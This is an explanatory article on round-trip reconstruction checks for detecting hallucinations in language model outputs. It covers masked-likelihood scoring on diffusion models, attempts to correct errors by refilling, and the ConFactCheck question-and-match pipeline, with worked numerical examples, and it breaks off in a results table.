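# Round-trip reconstruction checks for detecting hallucination in language model outputs

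## What a round-trip check is and when it carries information

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in response to a prompt. It writes fluently whether or not what it writes is true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence.

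A round-trip check looks for hallucinations without consulting a reference work, a human expert, or a list of correct answers. The tester removes or alters part of a model's output, has a model restore that part, and compares the result with the original. If the original content doesn't come back, the tester treats it as possibly made up. The check assumes that correct content is more likely to come back than made-up content, and this assumption holds better for some errors than for others.

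### Three kinds of wrong output

Some wrong outputs are unstable guesses. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term confabulations for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the molecular target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D.

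Other errors are stable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent when the answer is wrong and every repeated sample has the same meaning; its experiments used 15 samples per question. Such an error looks like a false belief, since the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Farquhar and colleagues attribute some of these errors to false material in the training data, such as common misconceptions, and distinguish them from confabulations because the mechanism differs. A test that relies on whether the model reproduces its answer can do little to detect these errors.

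Departing from a supplied source is a different kind of error, because the output is judged against the source rather than the world. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that is given a passage stating that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa and reports that the painting dates from the 17th century. A departure can also be true. In another of their examples, a model correctly states that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may well be accurate but isn't in the reference text. A model that has learned the date will probably restore it, so a round-trip check that relies on the model's memory would miss the addition. To catch it, the tester has to base the restoration on the source.

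Researchers often classify hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic instead, but they define the terms differently. Alansari and Luqman count anything the source does not support as an extrinsic hallucination, even if it is true. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, use the term only for output that is factually incorrect and has no grounding in the training data.

### How models write, and what a tester can see

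Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, write it as

P_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73%. At T = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at T = 0.2 it is above 99%. Near zero the model picks the top token practically every time, which researchers call greedy decoding.

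Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token after another, each conditioned on those before it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes how diffusion language models instead start from a sequence of only mask symbols and fill in or revise many positions over several steps. These models often write in blocks, working on the tokens within a block in parallel. They are trained to recover hidden tokens in texts, so filling a gap in a finished answer is very close to what they learned to do. An autoregressive model does not condition on the text to the right of a gap by default, so the tester must put that text into the prompt.

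In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) distinguish black-box methods, which need only the ability to send prompts and read replies, from white-box methods, which also need the model's weights, its internal states or at least its token probabilities. Round-trip checks can be either. Any customer of a commercial model can compare two pieces of text, but can read the probabilities of the original tokens only if the provider exposes them.

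### The procedure and its four forms

In a round-trip check, the tester damages part of an output and has a model restore it. This can be the model that wrote the output or a second model, called the verifier. The tester then compares the restored version with the original and records a reconstruction score, which measures how closely, or with what probability, the model recovered the original content. A low score is a warning that the output may contain a hallucination.

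The check has four forms, which differ in what the tester removes. In an invented example, a user asks who designed the Sydney Opera House and when it opened, and the model answers, "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House, which opened in 1973."

| Part removed | What the restoring model receives | What should come back |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The answer with blanks in place of "Utzon" and "1973" | The two missing words |
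| A fact | A new question: in what year did the Sydney Opera House open? | "1973" |
| The ending | The user's question and the answer as far as "which" | "opened in 1973" |
| The question | The answer alone | A question about the building's designer and opening date |

Vazhentsev and colleagues describe a token-removal score for diffusion models, based on the probability the model assigns to the original tokens that were hidden. Gupta and colleagues turn individual facts in a text into questions and ask them afresh. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off a model's written reasoning partway and let the model finish it again. Yehuda and colleagues rebuild the question from the answer.

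In all of these, the restoring model works from something in the first output, which distinguishes them from self-consistency sampling and semantic entropy. Self-consistency sampling asks the same question several times and measures how much the independent answers agree. Semantic entropy measures the spread of such answers after grouping those with the same meaning.

The keep rate is the share of the original output that stays in place while a model regenerates the rest. If nearly everything is kept, the model may be able to infer the missing part from the surrounding text, even when that part is false. If very little is kept, the model may have no realistic chance of reproducing a correct passage in recognizable form.

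### When reproduction tells right from wrong

All four forms depend on the assumption that a round trip will reproduce content the model has learned well but alter content it has invented. Gupta and colleagues explicitly assume that a model's answers stay consistent on factual matters at low temperature. Yehuda and colleagues reason that an invented answer has already moved away from the question, so a question rebuilt from it is likely to differ from the original. They borrow the idea from research on police interviews, where truthful people draw on memory and liars tend to contradict themselves. They also concede that some liars stay consistent and that honest witnesses sometimes misremember.

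Iwase and colleagues state the assumption in measurable terms. Let r_C be the probability that the original answer comes back when it was correct, and r_W the probability that it comes back when it was wrong. Reproduction is evidence of correctness only if r_C is greater than r_W. A model that consistently repeats its wrong answers has a high r_W, and one that often fails to reproduce its correct answers has a low r_C. In their experiments on cutting off the ending, r_C was higher than r_W for every model and benchmark they tried.

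In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 70 are right and 30 are wrong, and the two rates are r_C = 0.9 and r_W = 0.4.

| | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| All answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Share right | 84% | 28% | 70% |

Before the check, each answer had a 70% chance of being right. The check passes 75 answers, of which 84% are right, and flags 25, of which 28% are right. It therefore flags 7 correct answers and misses 12 wrong ones.

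If r_W rises to 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the model reproduces 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so 70% of the 90 reproduced answers are right. Of the 10 it fails to reproduce, 7 are right, which is also 70%. Although 90% of the answers pass, the check provides no information about which ones are right.

This situation is easy to produce by accident. Suppose an autoregressive model writes an answer with greedy decoding, and the tester cuts off the ending and has the same model continue greedily from the remaining text. Barring small numerical irregularities in the hardware, the model will produce the same ending. Both rates are then close to 1 because of the decoding setting alone.

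Reproduction multiplies the odds that an answer is right by r_C / r_W. In the example, the odds start at 70 to 30 and the ratio is 2.25, so the new odds are 5.25 to 1, or 84%. The result depends on the starting odds, so a reproduced answer is less likely to be right when the questions are hard. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right and the reproduction rates were unchanged, 50 answers would be reproduced and 18 of them would be right. A reproduced answer's chance of being right would rise from 20% to 36%, so it would still probably be wrong.

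Published work usually summarizes a detector's performance in a single number. The most common is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance. For a yes-or-no check, AUROC equals 0.5 + (r_C − r_W) / 2, which gives 0.75 in the example and 0.5 when the two rates are equal. Another measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), expresses how much discarding the most uncertain answers improves the quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is random discarding and 1 is ideal. In the example, discarding the 25 suspect answers raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. A perfect detector that discarded 25 wrong answers would raise it to 93%, so the check achieves 60% of the possible gain at this discard rate. PRR makes the same comparison across a range of discard rates.

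Checks with the same AUROC can make different errors. When r_C is 0.5 and r_W is 0, AUROC is again 0.75 and every reproduced answer is correct, but the check also flags half of the correct answers. When r_C is 1 and r_W is 0.5, AUROC is still 0.75 and every answer that isn't reproduced is wrong, but half of the wrong answers pass. Someone screening medical advice and someone filtering a large pool of training data would prefer different checks.

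Xiao and colleagues tested a closely related assumption for repeated sampling on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and the conversion of plain questions into database queries. They drew 30 outputs per item at a range of temperatures and measured the overlap between pairs of outputs. On all eight datasets, correct outputs resembled the other outputs more, on average, than incorrect ones did. A single question often supplies too little data to confirm this pattern statistically. The effect was weaker on two of the three database-query datasets when they used a model further trained on that task. They suggest that wrong outputs may vary less after such training, which would correspond to a higher r_W.

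### Origins in translation and question answering

An early version of the idea came from machine translation research. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) showed that neural translation systems could produce output unrelated to the source sentence, and that a simple search easily found such cases. Perturbing the source became a standard way to find them, partly because natural examples were scarce. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) notes that translation systems hallucinate far less often on clean text than models do in tasks such as summarization.

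Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a compact form of the test. They measured overlap with an adjusted form of BLEU, a standard score for shared word sequences. They translated each sentence and kept it only if the translation scored above 0.09 against a human reference. Then they added one common word to the front of the source sentence and translated it again. If the new translation scored below 0.01 against the old one, they counted it as a hallucination under perturbation.

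Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, added random misspellings and stray capital letters to the types of disturbance. In one case, the model translated an English passage about Republicans living abroad, with a few letters missing, into a Chinese notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

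Unlike in the later checks, the hallucination in the translation studies is the second output, the one produced after the disturbance. A sentence counted only if its first translation was passable, so a drastic change showed that the model was fragile but not that the original translation was bad. Raunak and colleagues also found that memorized sentences were more fragile. They compared the 100 training sentences that their models had memorized most strongly with 100 random ones, and the test caught 51 of the memorized sentences but only one of the random ones. With a cruder measure of memorization, the difference shrank to 8 against 4. These were small translation models, so the numbers should not be applied to modern chat models, but they are a reason not to assume that what a model has stored will survive a disturbance.

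The name, and the step of comparing a restored answer with the original, come from question answering. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) wanted to generate millions of question-answer pairs for training and needed a way to remove bad ones. One model picked a short answer from a passage, a second wrote a question to fit that answer, and a third answered the question from the passage. They kept the pair only if the two answers matched. For example, from a passage about Boston playing in the first modern World Series in 1903, the models extracted "1903", generated a question about when the Red Sox first went to the World Series, and answered it with "1903", so the pair passed.

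In a hand inspection, 39% of 46 kept examples were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. The filter therefore carried information, although most of the examples it kept were wrong. In their larger runs, it kept 30 to 40% of the candidates. If the inspected examples are typical, r_C was roughly 0.5 to 0.6 and r_W was between a quarter and a third, but these estimates are loose because the samples are small. Models trained on the filtered pairs still did better than models trained on unfiltered ones. Alberti and colleagues named back-translation, which trains translation systems on machine-made sentence pairs, as an inspiration. They offered only a sketch of why the filter works, and they called it speculative.

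Their setting was easier than the one hallucination detectors usually face, because the model had the passage on the return trip and could find the correct answer in it. A chatbot asked for a historical date often has only what it retained from training.

Later users of the filter disagreed about which model should do the checking. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a different, preferably stronger, model than the one being trained. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 writes a question and answer, then answers the question again from the passage. The researchers discard the pair if the two answers differ, assuming the question is flawed, and accept that they may lose some good pairs. A mismatch could equally come from an error in the first or second answer, and comparing the two cannot show the cause.

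## Masking parts of an answer and scoring the refill

Masking individual tokens is the form of the check best suited to diffusion language models, because most of them are trained to generate text by restoring masked tokens. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method for these masked diffusion models. The training program takes a clean text, picks a masking rate at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a mask symbol with that probability. The model then gives a probability for every possible token at each masked position, and training raises the probability of the original one. Because the rate varies, the training texts range from having a single masked token to being almost entirely masked.

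A tester can hide parts of a finished answer and have a masked diffusion model predict them. In one run, the model uses the text on both sides of each gap to assign a probability to every hidden token, so the tester doesn't have to judge whether two differently worded answers agree. In principle, the model could also check another system's answer, but the main study of the method, by Vazhentsev and colleagues, scored each model on its own output.

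### The masked likelihood score

Their score has the name MCNLL, for Monte Carlo masked negative log-likelihood. "Monte Carlo" means that it averages over random draws. They took the estimator from Nie and colleagues, who developed the original LLaDA diffusion model, and used it as a warning sign for bad answers:

MCNLL(x, y) = −(1/N) Σ_m (|y| / l_m) Σ_{i in M_m} log p(y_i | z_m, x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and N is the number of draws, which was 16 in the study. In draw m, the tester picks a whole number l_m from 1 to |y| uniformly at random and masks that many randomly chosen tokens. M_m is the set of masked positions, and z_m is the answer with those positions masked. The term p(y_i | z_m, x) is the probability the model gives to the original token y_i when it has the prompt and the visible remainder of the answer. The logarithm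 is natural. A masked token adds nothing to the score if the model gives it probability 1, and adds more as that probability falls, so a high score is a sign of possible hallucination. The factor |y| / l_m scales each draw up to the length of the whole answer, which makes draws with different numbers of masked tokens comparable.

In a hypothetical answer of four tokens, two draws might go like this:

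| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens hidden | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities of the originals | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sum of −log p | 0.105 + 2.303 = 2.408 | 0.223 |
| Scaling factor | 4 / 2 = 2 | 4 / 1 = 4 |
| Score of the draw | 4.82 | 0.89 |

The two draws have a mean score of 2.85, which divided by the four tokens gives a length-normalized score of 0.71. Nearly all of the first draw's score comes from the one token with a probability of 0.1. If a third draw hid only that token and the model again gave it a probability of 0.1, the draw would score 9.21. An average over a handful of draws can therefore be misleading. Nie and colleagues suggested 128 draws, while Vazhentsev and colleagues found that using more than 16 usually brought no further gain and took much longer.

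### Why the score measures typicality

In a two-token example, the average score converges to the negative log probability that the model writes the answer from nothing, one token at a time. The answer is "Jørn Utzon", each name is one token, and the model gives each name a probability of 0.4 when both are hidden and 0.99 when the other is visible. Half of the draws hide both names and score −log 0.4 − log 0.4 = 1.83. The other half hide one name and score 2 × (−log 0.99) = 0.02, so the average is 0.93. If the model writes both names from nothing, in either order, the probability of producing "Jørn Utzon" is 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396, and −log 0.396 is also 0.93.

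For longer answers too, the expected value of MCNLL is the negative log-probability of writing exactly this answer one token at a time, averaged over every order in which the model could fill the positions. This average can't be lower than the negative log-likelihood of the answer under random-order writing, which is why Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of an upper bound.

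MCNLL therefore measures how typical a text is for the model, given the prompt. It tracks truth only to the extent that the model assigns higher probability to true answers than to false ones. A popular misconception can score well, and a correct answer can score badly if it is an obscure date or is worded unusually.

The keep rate also affects whether the refill exposes an error. Suppose a model wrongly answers that Frank Gehry designed the Sydney Opera House. If the tester hides only "Gehry", the model still sees "Frank" and a sentence about a famous building, and it will probably restore the false name with high confidence. Hiding both names makes the model rely more on what it has learned about the building. Even that may fail if a longer answer repeats the false name further down, because the model can copy it from there. MCNLL chooses the number of hidden tokens at random, which produces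 a mix of easy and hard draws. It does not aim the hard draws at names, dates and figures, where a mistake would matter most.

### Results on diffusion models

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested four diffusion models on eight datasets. LLaDA-1.5, Dream and ReFusion are masked models with seven or eight billion parameters. DiffusionGemma has 26 billion parameters and works without masks, so MCNLL does not apply to it. The datasets covered multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), general knowledge (TriviaQA), conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), school arithmetic (GSM8k), summaries of news and chats (XSum and SamSum), and translation into English from French and German (WMT14 and WMT19). Six had 2,000 test items each, and the smallest had 819.

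The models wrote their main answers with greedy decoding. The researchers computed PRR only over the range where a user discards up to half of the answers. They marked answers on MMLU and GSM8k as right or wrong. For the other six datasets they used automatic quality scores, so a bad output may be a clumsy translation rather than a false statement. On MMLU the models wrote a single token, so the researchers did no masking, and the MMLU figures don't measure how well refilling gaps works in a longer text.

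These are the mean PRR values across the eight datasets:

| Score | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCNLL | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | – |
| MCNLL, length-normalized | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.15 | – |
| Confidence when each token is fixed | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D-CoCoA, local version | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D-CoCoA, global version | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
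| TraceDet (trained) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DynHD (trained) | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| KLE (repeated sampling) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

On LLaDA-1.5, MCNLL scored 0.26, while the plain probability of the answer, taken from the last step of generation, scored 0.11. KLE, which samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings vary, scored 0.36, the highest of the existing sampling methods. Its lead over MCNLL was largest on general knowledge, at 0.60 to 0.31. On school arithmetic, MCNLL scored higher, at 0.23 to 0.17.

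Length normalization lowered the mean on LLaDA-1.5 from 0.26 to 0.16 but raised it on Dream from 0.24 to 0.36. The arithmetic results on LLaDA-1.5 suggest one reason. MCNLL fell from 0.23 to −0.02 after normalization, which means that most of its signal had come from the length of the answer, presumably because longer solutions were wrong more often. On Dream's translations, length seems to have been noise, since normalization raised the French result from 0.00 to 0.45 and the German one from 0.06 to 0.46. Anyone using MCNLL would have to try both versions on labeled examples from the intended task.

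MCNLL can also replace the ordinary answer probability in methods that combine probability with repeated sampling. On LLaDA-1.5, this raised the score of semantic entropy from 0.19 to 0.27. It raised the score of CoCoA, which multiplies an answer's improbability by its disagreement with sampled answers, from 0.21 to 0.38, slightly better than KLE. On Dream, the score of semantic entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.15, a clear exception to the improvement that Vazhentsev and colleagues call consistent.

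They also scored LLaDA-1.5's answers by how improbable each one was under GPT-2, an older autoregressive model. The mean PRR was 0.05, and on three datasets the score ranked good answers as more suspect than bad ones. It correlated moderately with quality only in translation, where quality depends heavily on fluency. The probability of an answer under an unrelated model was thus almost useless for detecting bad answers. What MCNLL detects seems to depend on the prompt and on what the tested model has learned.

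The researchers report no error bars and rely instead on fixed random seeds, greedy decoding and the breadth of their tests, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Cheaper signals from the writing process

MCNLL requires 16 extra runs of the model after the answer is complete. But a diffusion model has already filled a series of gaps to write the answer, and a tester can record what happened during that process.

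The best single signal of this kind on LLaDA-1.5 was the model's confidence when it filled in each token. The tester records the probability of each chosen token at the step when it replaced the mask, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over the answer. This signal reached 0.33, clearly more than MCNLL, and needed no extra runs. It did better possibly because much of the answer is still blank when the model fills in a token, whereas in the refilling test the rest of a false claim is often in place and helps the model guess the missing part. Measuring this confidence is not strictly a round-trip check, since the tester removes nothing from the answer.

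Other signals follow the drafts. At every step the model has a best guess for all the positions it is working on, including those it has not yet fixed. The tester can compare each of these drafts with the final answer, using a small model that rates similarity of meaning, and average the differences:

AD = (1/T) Σ_t D(draft_t, y)

T is the number of steps and D is the dissimilarity between a draft and the final answer y. A high value means the model settled on its answer late. On LLaDA-1.5, this scored 0.20 when the researchers tracked the whole text. Counting how often the most probable token at a position changed between steps scored 0.17, and counting total model runs scored 0.21. The draft-based signals are useless when the model writes its answer in a single step, as LLaDA-1.5 did on MMLU.

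Vazhentsev and colleagues also link the drafts to the training objective by proving that the average dissimilarity cannot exceed the training loss, provided that the model is perfectly calibrated and the comparison of meanings is perfect. If such a model gives its current best guess probability p, the guess will be wrong with probability 1 − p. This is never greater than −log p, and the training loss is a sum of terms of that kind. The theorem concerns averages over texts like those in the training data, so it gives no guarantee for an individual answer. But it makes it plausible that unstable drafts and a high MCNLL both indicate text that is hard for the model to restore.

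The combined score, D-CoCoA, multiplies the two types of evidence. The local version multiplies the negative logarithm of the confidence at the moment of fixing by the dissimilarity of the drafts within each block of text. The global version multiplies length-normalized MCNLL by the dissimilarity over the whole text and by the number of model runs. Because the factors are multiplied, a single factor near zero makes an answer look safe. D-CoCoA will miss a false answer that the model fixes with great confidence from the start, because both factors are small.

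The local version's main advantage is that it needs little computation. On general knowledge questions it added about 0.2 trillion arithmetic operations per answer, where KLE added 95 trillion. On arithmetic problems the figures were 3.9 trillion and 1,870 trillion. Its mean PRR on LLaDA-1.5 was 0.35, almost the same as KLE's. Adding the agreement with two sampled answers raised it to 0.38, but required part of the computation that the local version avoids. The global version needs more computation than the local one because it includes the 16 masked runs.

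These scores still miss many errors. The confidence score separated DiffusionGemma's good outputs from its bad ones with an AUROC of only 0.635, and global D-CoCoA did so with 0.631.

Two earlier detectors learn from labeled examples what a suspicious series of drafts looks like. TraceDet trains a classifier on the model's uncertainty at each step and picks out the most informative steps. DynHD also uses token changes and the model's internal states, and measures how far the process departs from how a correct answer usually develops. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained both on up to 1,000 examples from the same dataset they tested them on, which is the most favorable setting for a trained detector, but on LLaDA-1.5 both scored below the untrained confidence at the moment of fixing. On Dream they scored higher than it, at 0.42 and 0.39 against 0.38. These results give no strong reason to collect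 labels when the untrained signals are available, although labels could be worth collecting for a single task where they are plentiful.

### Models without a mask token

DiffusionGemma is a uniform diffusion model, which starts from random tokens instead of mask symbols and can change any token at any step. Its vocabulary contains no mask token, so a tester can't mark a position as blank, which MCNLL requires. Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced MCNLL in the global version of D-CoCoA with the model's confidence in each token when it is fixed.

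A tester could instead replace some of the answer's tokens with random ones. The model would then have to work out which tokens were wrong before it could restore them. Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Sumi 墨*, used a likelihood estimate based on this kind of damage to rank the answer options in multiple-choice benchmarks when evaluating their own uniform diffusion model. Whether the estimate would also detect hallucinations is an open question.

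### Whether refilling corrects errors or repeats them

A detector only has to show that something is wrong, but it would be more useful if the restored version were also right. Diffusion models seem well suited to this because they can revise a text in place. Uniform diffusion models look especially promising because they can change any token at any step.

Ye and colleagues tried this with Sumi, a seven-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch on 1.5 trillion tokens. They took 30 questions from each of four tasks: school arithmetic, two sets of programming problems, and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. After the model had written its answer, they let the denoising continue for up to seven more passes over the text. Between 58% and 100% of the extra steps overwrote at least one token, but the model later reversed most of these edits, and no more than 1% of the final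 tokens differed from the first version. One of the 120 final answers changed, and accuracy stayed the same on every task.

The model answered 33% of the questions correctly on the full arithmetic benchmark, so around 20 of the 30 sampled questions probably had wrong answers. At most one of those wrong answers changed, so r_W was about 0.95 or higher. Since r_C must also have been close to 1, an answer that survived was hardly more likely to be right than before. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the knowledge to improve its answers on these tasks. Because the samples were small, they describe the experiment as a pointer for further study. The test was also mild, because the old token, which masking would have hidden, stayed in view while the model reconsidered it.

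A more specific explanation for models trained only with masks is that their training loss counts only the masked positions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, every visible token in training is correct, so the model gets no signal about whether a visible token is right or wrong. Many samplers also never change a token once the model has filled it in.

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, tested the effect of training directly. They trained small models, with up to 320 million parameters, either on masks alone or on a mixture in which some tokens were replaced by random ones. Then they gave each model its own finished text and let it replace tokens one by one, always choosing the replacement with the highest probability, until the text stopped changing. All the models changed a similar number of tokens, up to 10%. The text improved substantially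 only for the models that had seen random tokens in training. The mask-only version of their model improved slightly, which they attribute to a few random tokens that had entered its training for numerical reasons. A standard masked diffusion model made its text worse.

They measured quality by the text's probability under a larger language model, which again measures typicality. Two of their examples show how far this can be from accuracy. In one, the model corrected a statement that Mexico City is the largest city in France by changing the country to Mexico. In the other, Alice has five apples, gives two to Bob and is left with none. The model changed "2" to "all", which made the sentence consistent but altered the premise to fit the wrong result. A hallucination detector would count both edits as failures to reproduce the original, and both originals did contain an error. But a user who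 accepted the second edit would have a text that no longer described the original problem.

Several methods try to get corrections from mask-only models without further training by hiding low-confidence tokens again during writing. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec et al., 2026) compared three such methods with ordinary writing on LLaDA and Dream, using two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. One of them, WINO, estimates how probable each token would be if it were hidden and the rest of the text were visible, which is very close to an MCNLL draw with a single gap. When the models wrote in blocks of 32 tokens, a common setting, WINO raised the best accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, within the margin of error. With blocks of 128 tokens, it gained 1.3 and 1.5 points, but the results were still worse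 than ordinary writing with short blocks.

Most of the tokens that WINO hid came back unchanged, even though it had selected them because they looked doubtful. A check that looks only at whether the original text returns could therefore miss errors. A score based on probabilities is less affected. If a wrong token returned with a probability of 0.4 and a right one with 0.95, both would match the original text, but MCNLL would score them differently. Frković and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the models rather than in the rule for choosing tokens, and that effective remasking may require changes to training.

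### Training a model to find bad tokens

Zhang and colleagues first measured how well existing models locate errors. They took correct programs, replaced between one and five tokens with others of the same type, such as a plus sign with a minus sign, and kept only the programs that then failed their tests. When one token was replaced, Dream assigned it the lowest probability in the program only 9% of the time, and LLaDA 18%. The replaced token was among the five lowest 59% of the time for Dream and 77% for LLaDA. The models scored the tokens while they were visible, which they had not been trained to do, so they may locate errors better if the tester hides each token first.

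The remedy was a small change to the training. After masking some tokens, the researchers replaced 10% of the visible ones with random tokens and trained the model to predict the originals there too. They compared this with an equal amount of extra training on masks alone, starting from LLaDA with eight billion parameters:

| | Planted error ranked most suspect | Programs repaired after one step | Programs repaired after four steps |
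|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17% | 55% | 60% |
| Extra training on masks | 15% | 60% | 61% |
| Extra training on masks and wrong tokens | 61% | 73% | 62% |

The first column covers only HumanEval, one of the four collections of programs. Across all four, the advantage in locating errors was smaller but still large, at 69% against 39%. The advantage shrank after four steps mostly because the extra training had led the model to format its answers in a way that made the scoring program treat many of them as empty.

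The training made a visible token's probability a useful sign of whether the token was right. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.19 to wrong tokens and 0.97 to right ones. A tester could use a gap that large to flag wrong tokens in a single run, without masking anything.

In *Don't Settle Too Early*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further and gave their model, RemeDi, a separate output that scores its confidence in every token. RemeDi is also built from LLaDA. In the first stage of training, it learns to give high scores to original tokens and low scores to random replacements. In the second, the researchers reward it for good final answers. While writing, RemeDi hides any token whose score has become too low and fills the gap later, when more of the text is available. In their illustration, it first writes that something was "left for the pies" and later replaces "left"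 with "used". RemeDi solved 89% of the problems in the school arithmetic benchmark and 73% of those in HumanEval, which Huang and colleagues report as the best results among open diffusion models at the time. These results reflect the whole training program, including the rewards for correct answers, so they don't measure how reliably the confidence score picks out false statements.

Both approaches begin with errors the researchers planted, and a random wrong token is usually easier to spot than a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a smaller, half-billion-parameter model by planting tokens from among the model's own five most likely choices. The specially trained version still located errors better than the version trained on masks alone, but its lead in ranking the error first was about half as large.

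They also gave the models failed programs that the models had written themselves. These differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, compared with one token for the easiest planted cases, and none of the training methods produced meaningful repairs. Invented facts in an ordinary answer are likely to be more like these programs than like the planted errors, because the model chose the words itself and the mistake may run through several sentences that support each other.

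## Removing one fact at a time and asking for it again

A tester can remove a fact from a chat model's answer and ask for it again as a question, since an ordinary chat model can't fill a blank in the middle of a text the way a diffusion model can. If the model wrote that Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen, the tester opens a new conversation and asks where Utzon was born. The new conversation doesn't contain the rest of the answer, so the model can't copy a false name or date from it.

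Asking a question also keeps the new answer on the same topic as the original claim. Farquhar and colleagues considered having a model regenerate each sentence of a biography from the text before it, but the new sentence often covered something else, such as the person's family instead of their profession. Such differences reflected uncertainty about which fact to mention next, not about the fact itself. The researchers therefore extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online. For each claim, they had a language model write questions that the claim could answer, and they put every question to GPT-4 three times. The semantic entropy of the new answers and the original claim separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

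### The ConFactCheck pipeline

Gupta and colleagues built a version, ConFactCheck, that asks each question only once. It replaces pronouns with the names they stand for and splits the answer into sentences. A tagging program then picks out the named entities in each sentence, such as people, places and dates, as the key facts. In their example, a sentence states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, and the program takes three facts from it: Argentina, the World Cup and the list of years.

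A small language model trained to write questions receives the sentence and one of the facts, and writes a question whose answer is that fact. The model doing the checking then answers the question at low temperature. Its prompt contains the question and an instruction to answer it, but none of the original text. When asked for the years, it gives 1978, 1986 and 2022.

GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each new answer matches the original fact. Its prompt allows abbreviations, aliases and partial names, so "Vancouver" matches "Vancouver, British Columbia". A match scores 0, and a mismatch, such as the list of years here, scores 1.

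ConFactCheck then tests how confident the model was in the facts that match. It applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a set of numbers fits a given distribution, to the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. If the test can't rule out an even spread at the 5% significance level, the fact's score changes from 0 to 1. Five values are very few for such a test, so it may flag facts that the model restored fairly confidently. A sentence's score is the average over its facts. If Argentina and the World Cup both pass, the example sentence scores one third.

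A tester who can't read the model's token probabilities can still run the question-and-match part, or have an open model do the whole check.

### Scores and cost

Gupta and colleagues used two open models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with seven billion. For three question-answering datasets, the models wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini labeled them by comparing them with reference answers. The fourth dataset, WikiBio, contains 238 biographies written by GPT-3, with a label for every sentence.

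The results are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). This measure averages the share of flagged items that really are hallucinations as the tester loosens the threshold to catch more of them. A perfect detector scores 1, but chance is not 0.5: a detector that guesses at random scores about the share of hallucinations in the data. Of the competing methods, HaDes uses features of single words, SAC³ rewords the question, and INSIDE reads the model's internal states. The two SelfCheck methods compare the answer with repeated samples, MQAG through questions and Prompt by asking a model. Each cell gives Llama's result and then Qwen's:

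| Dataset | HaDes | SAC³ | INSIDE | SelfCheck-MQAG | SelfCheck-Prompt | ConFactCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
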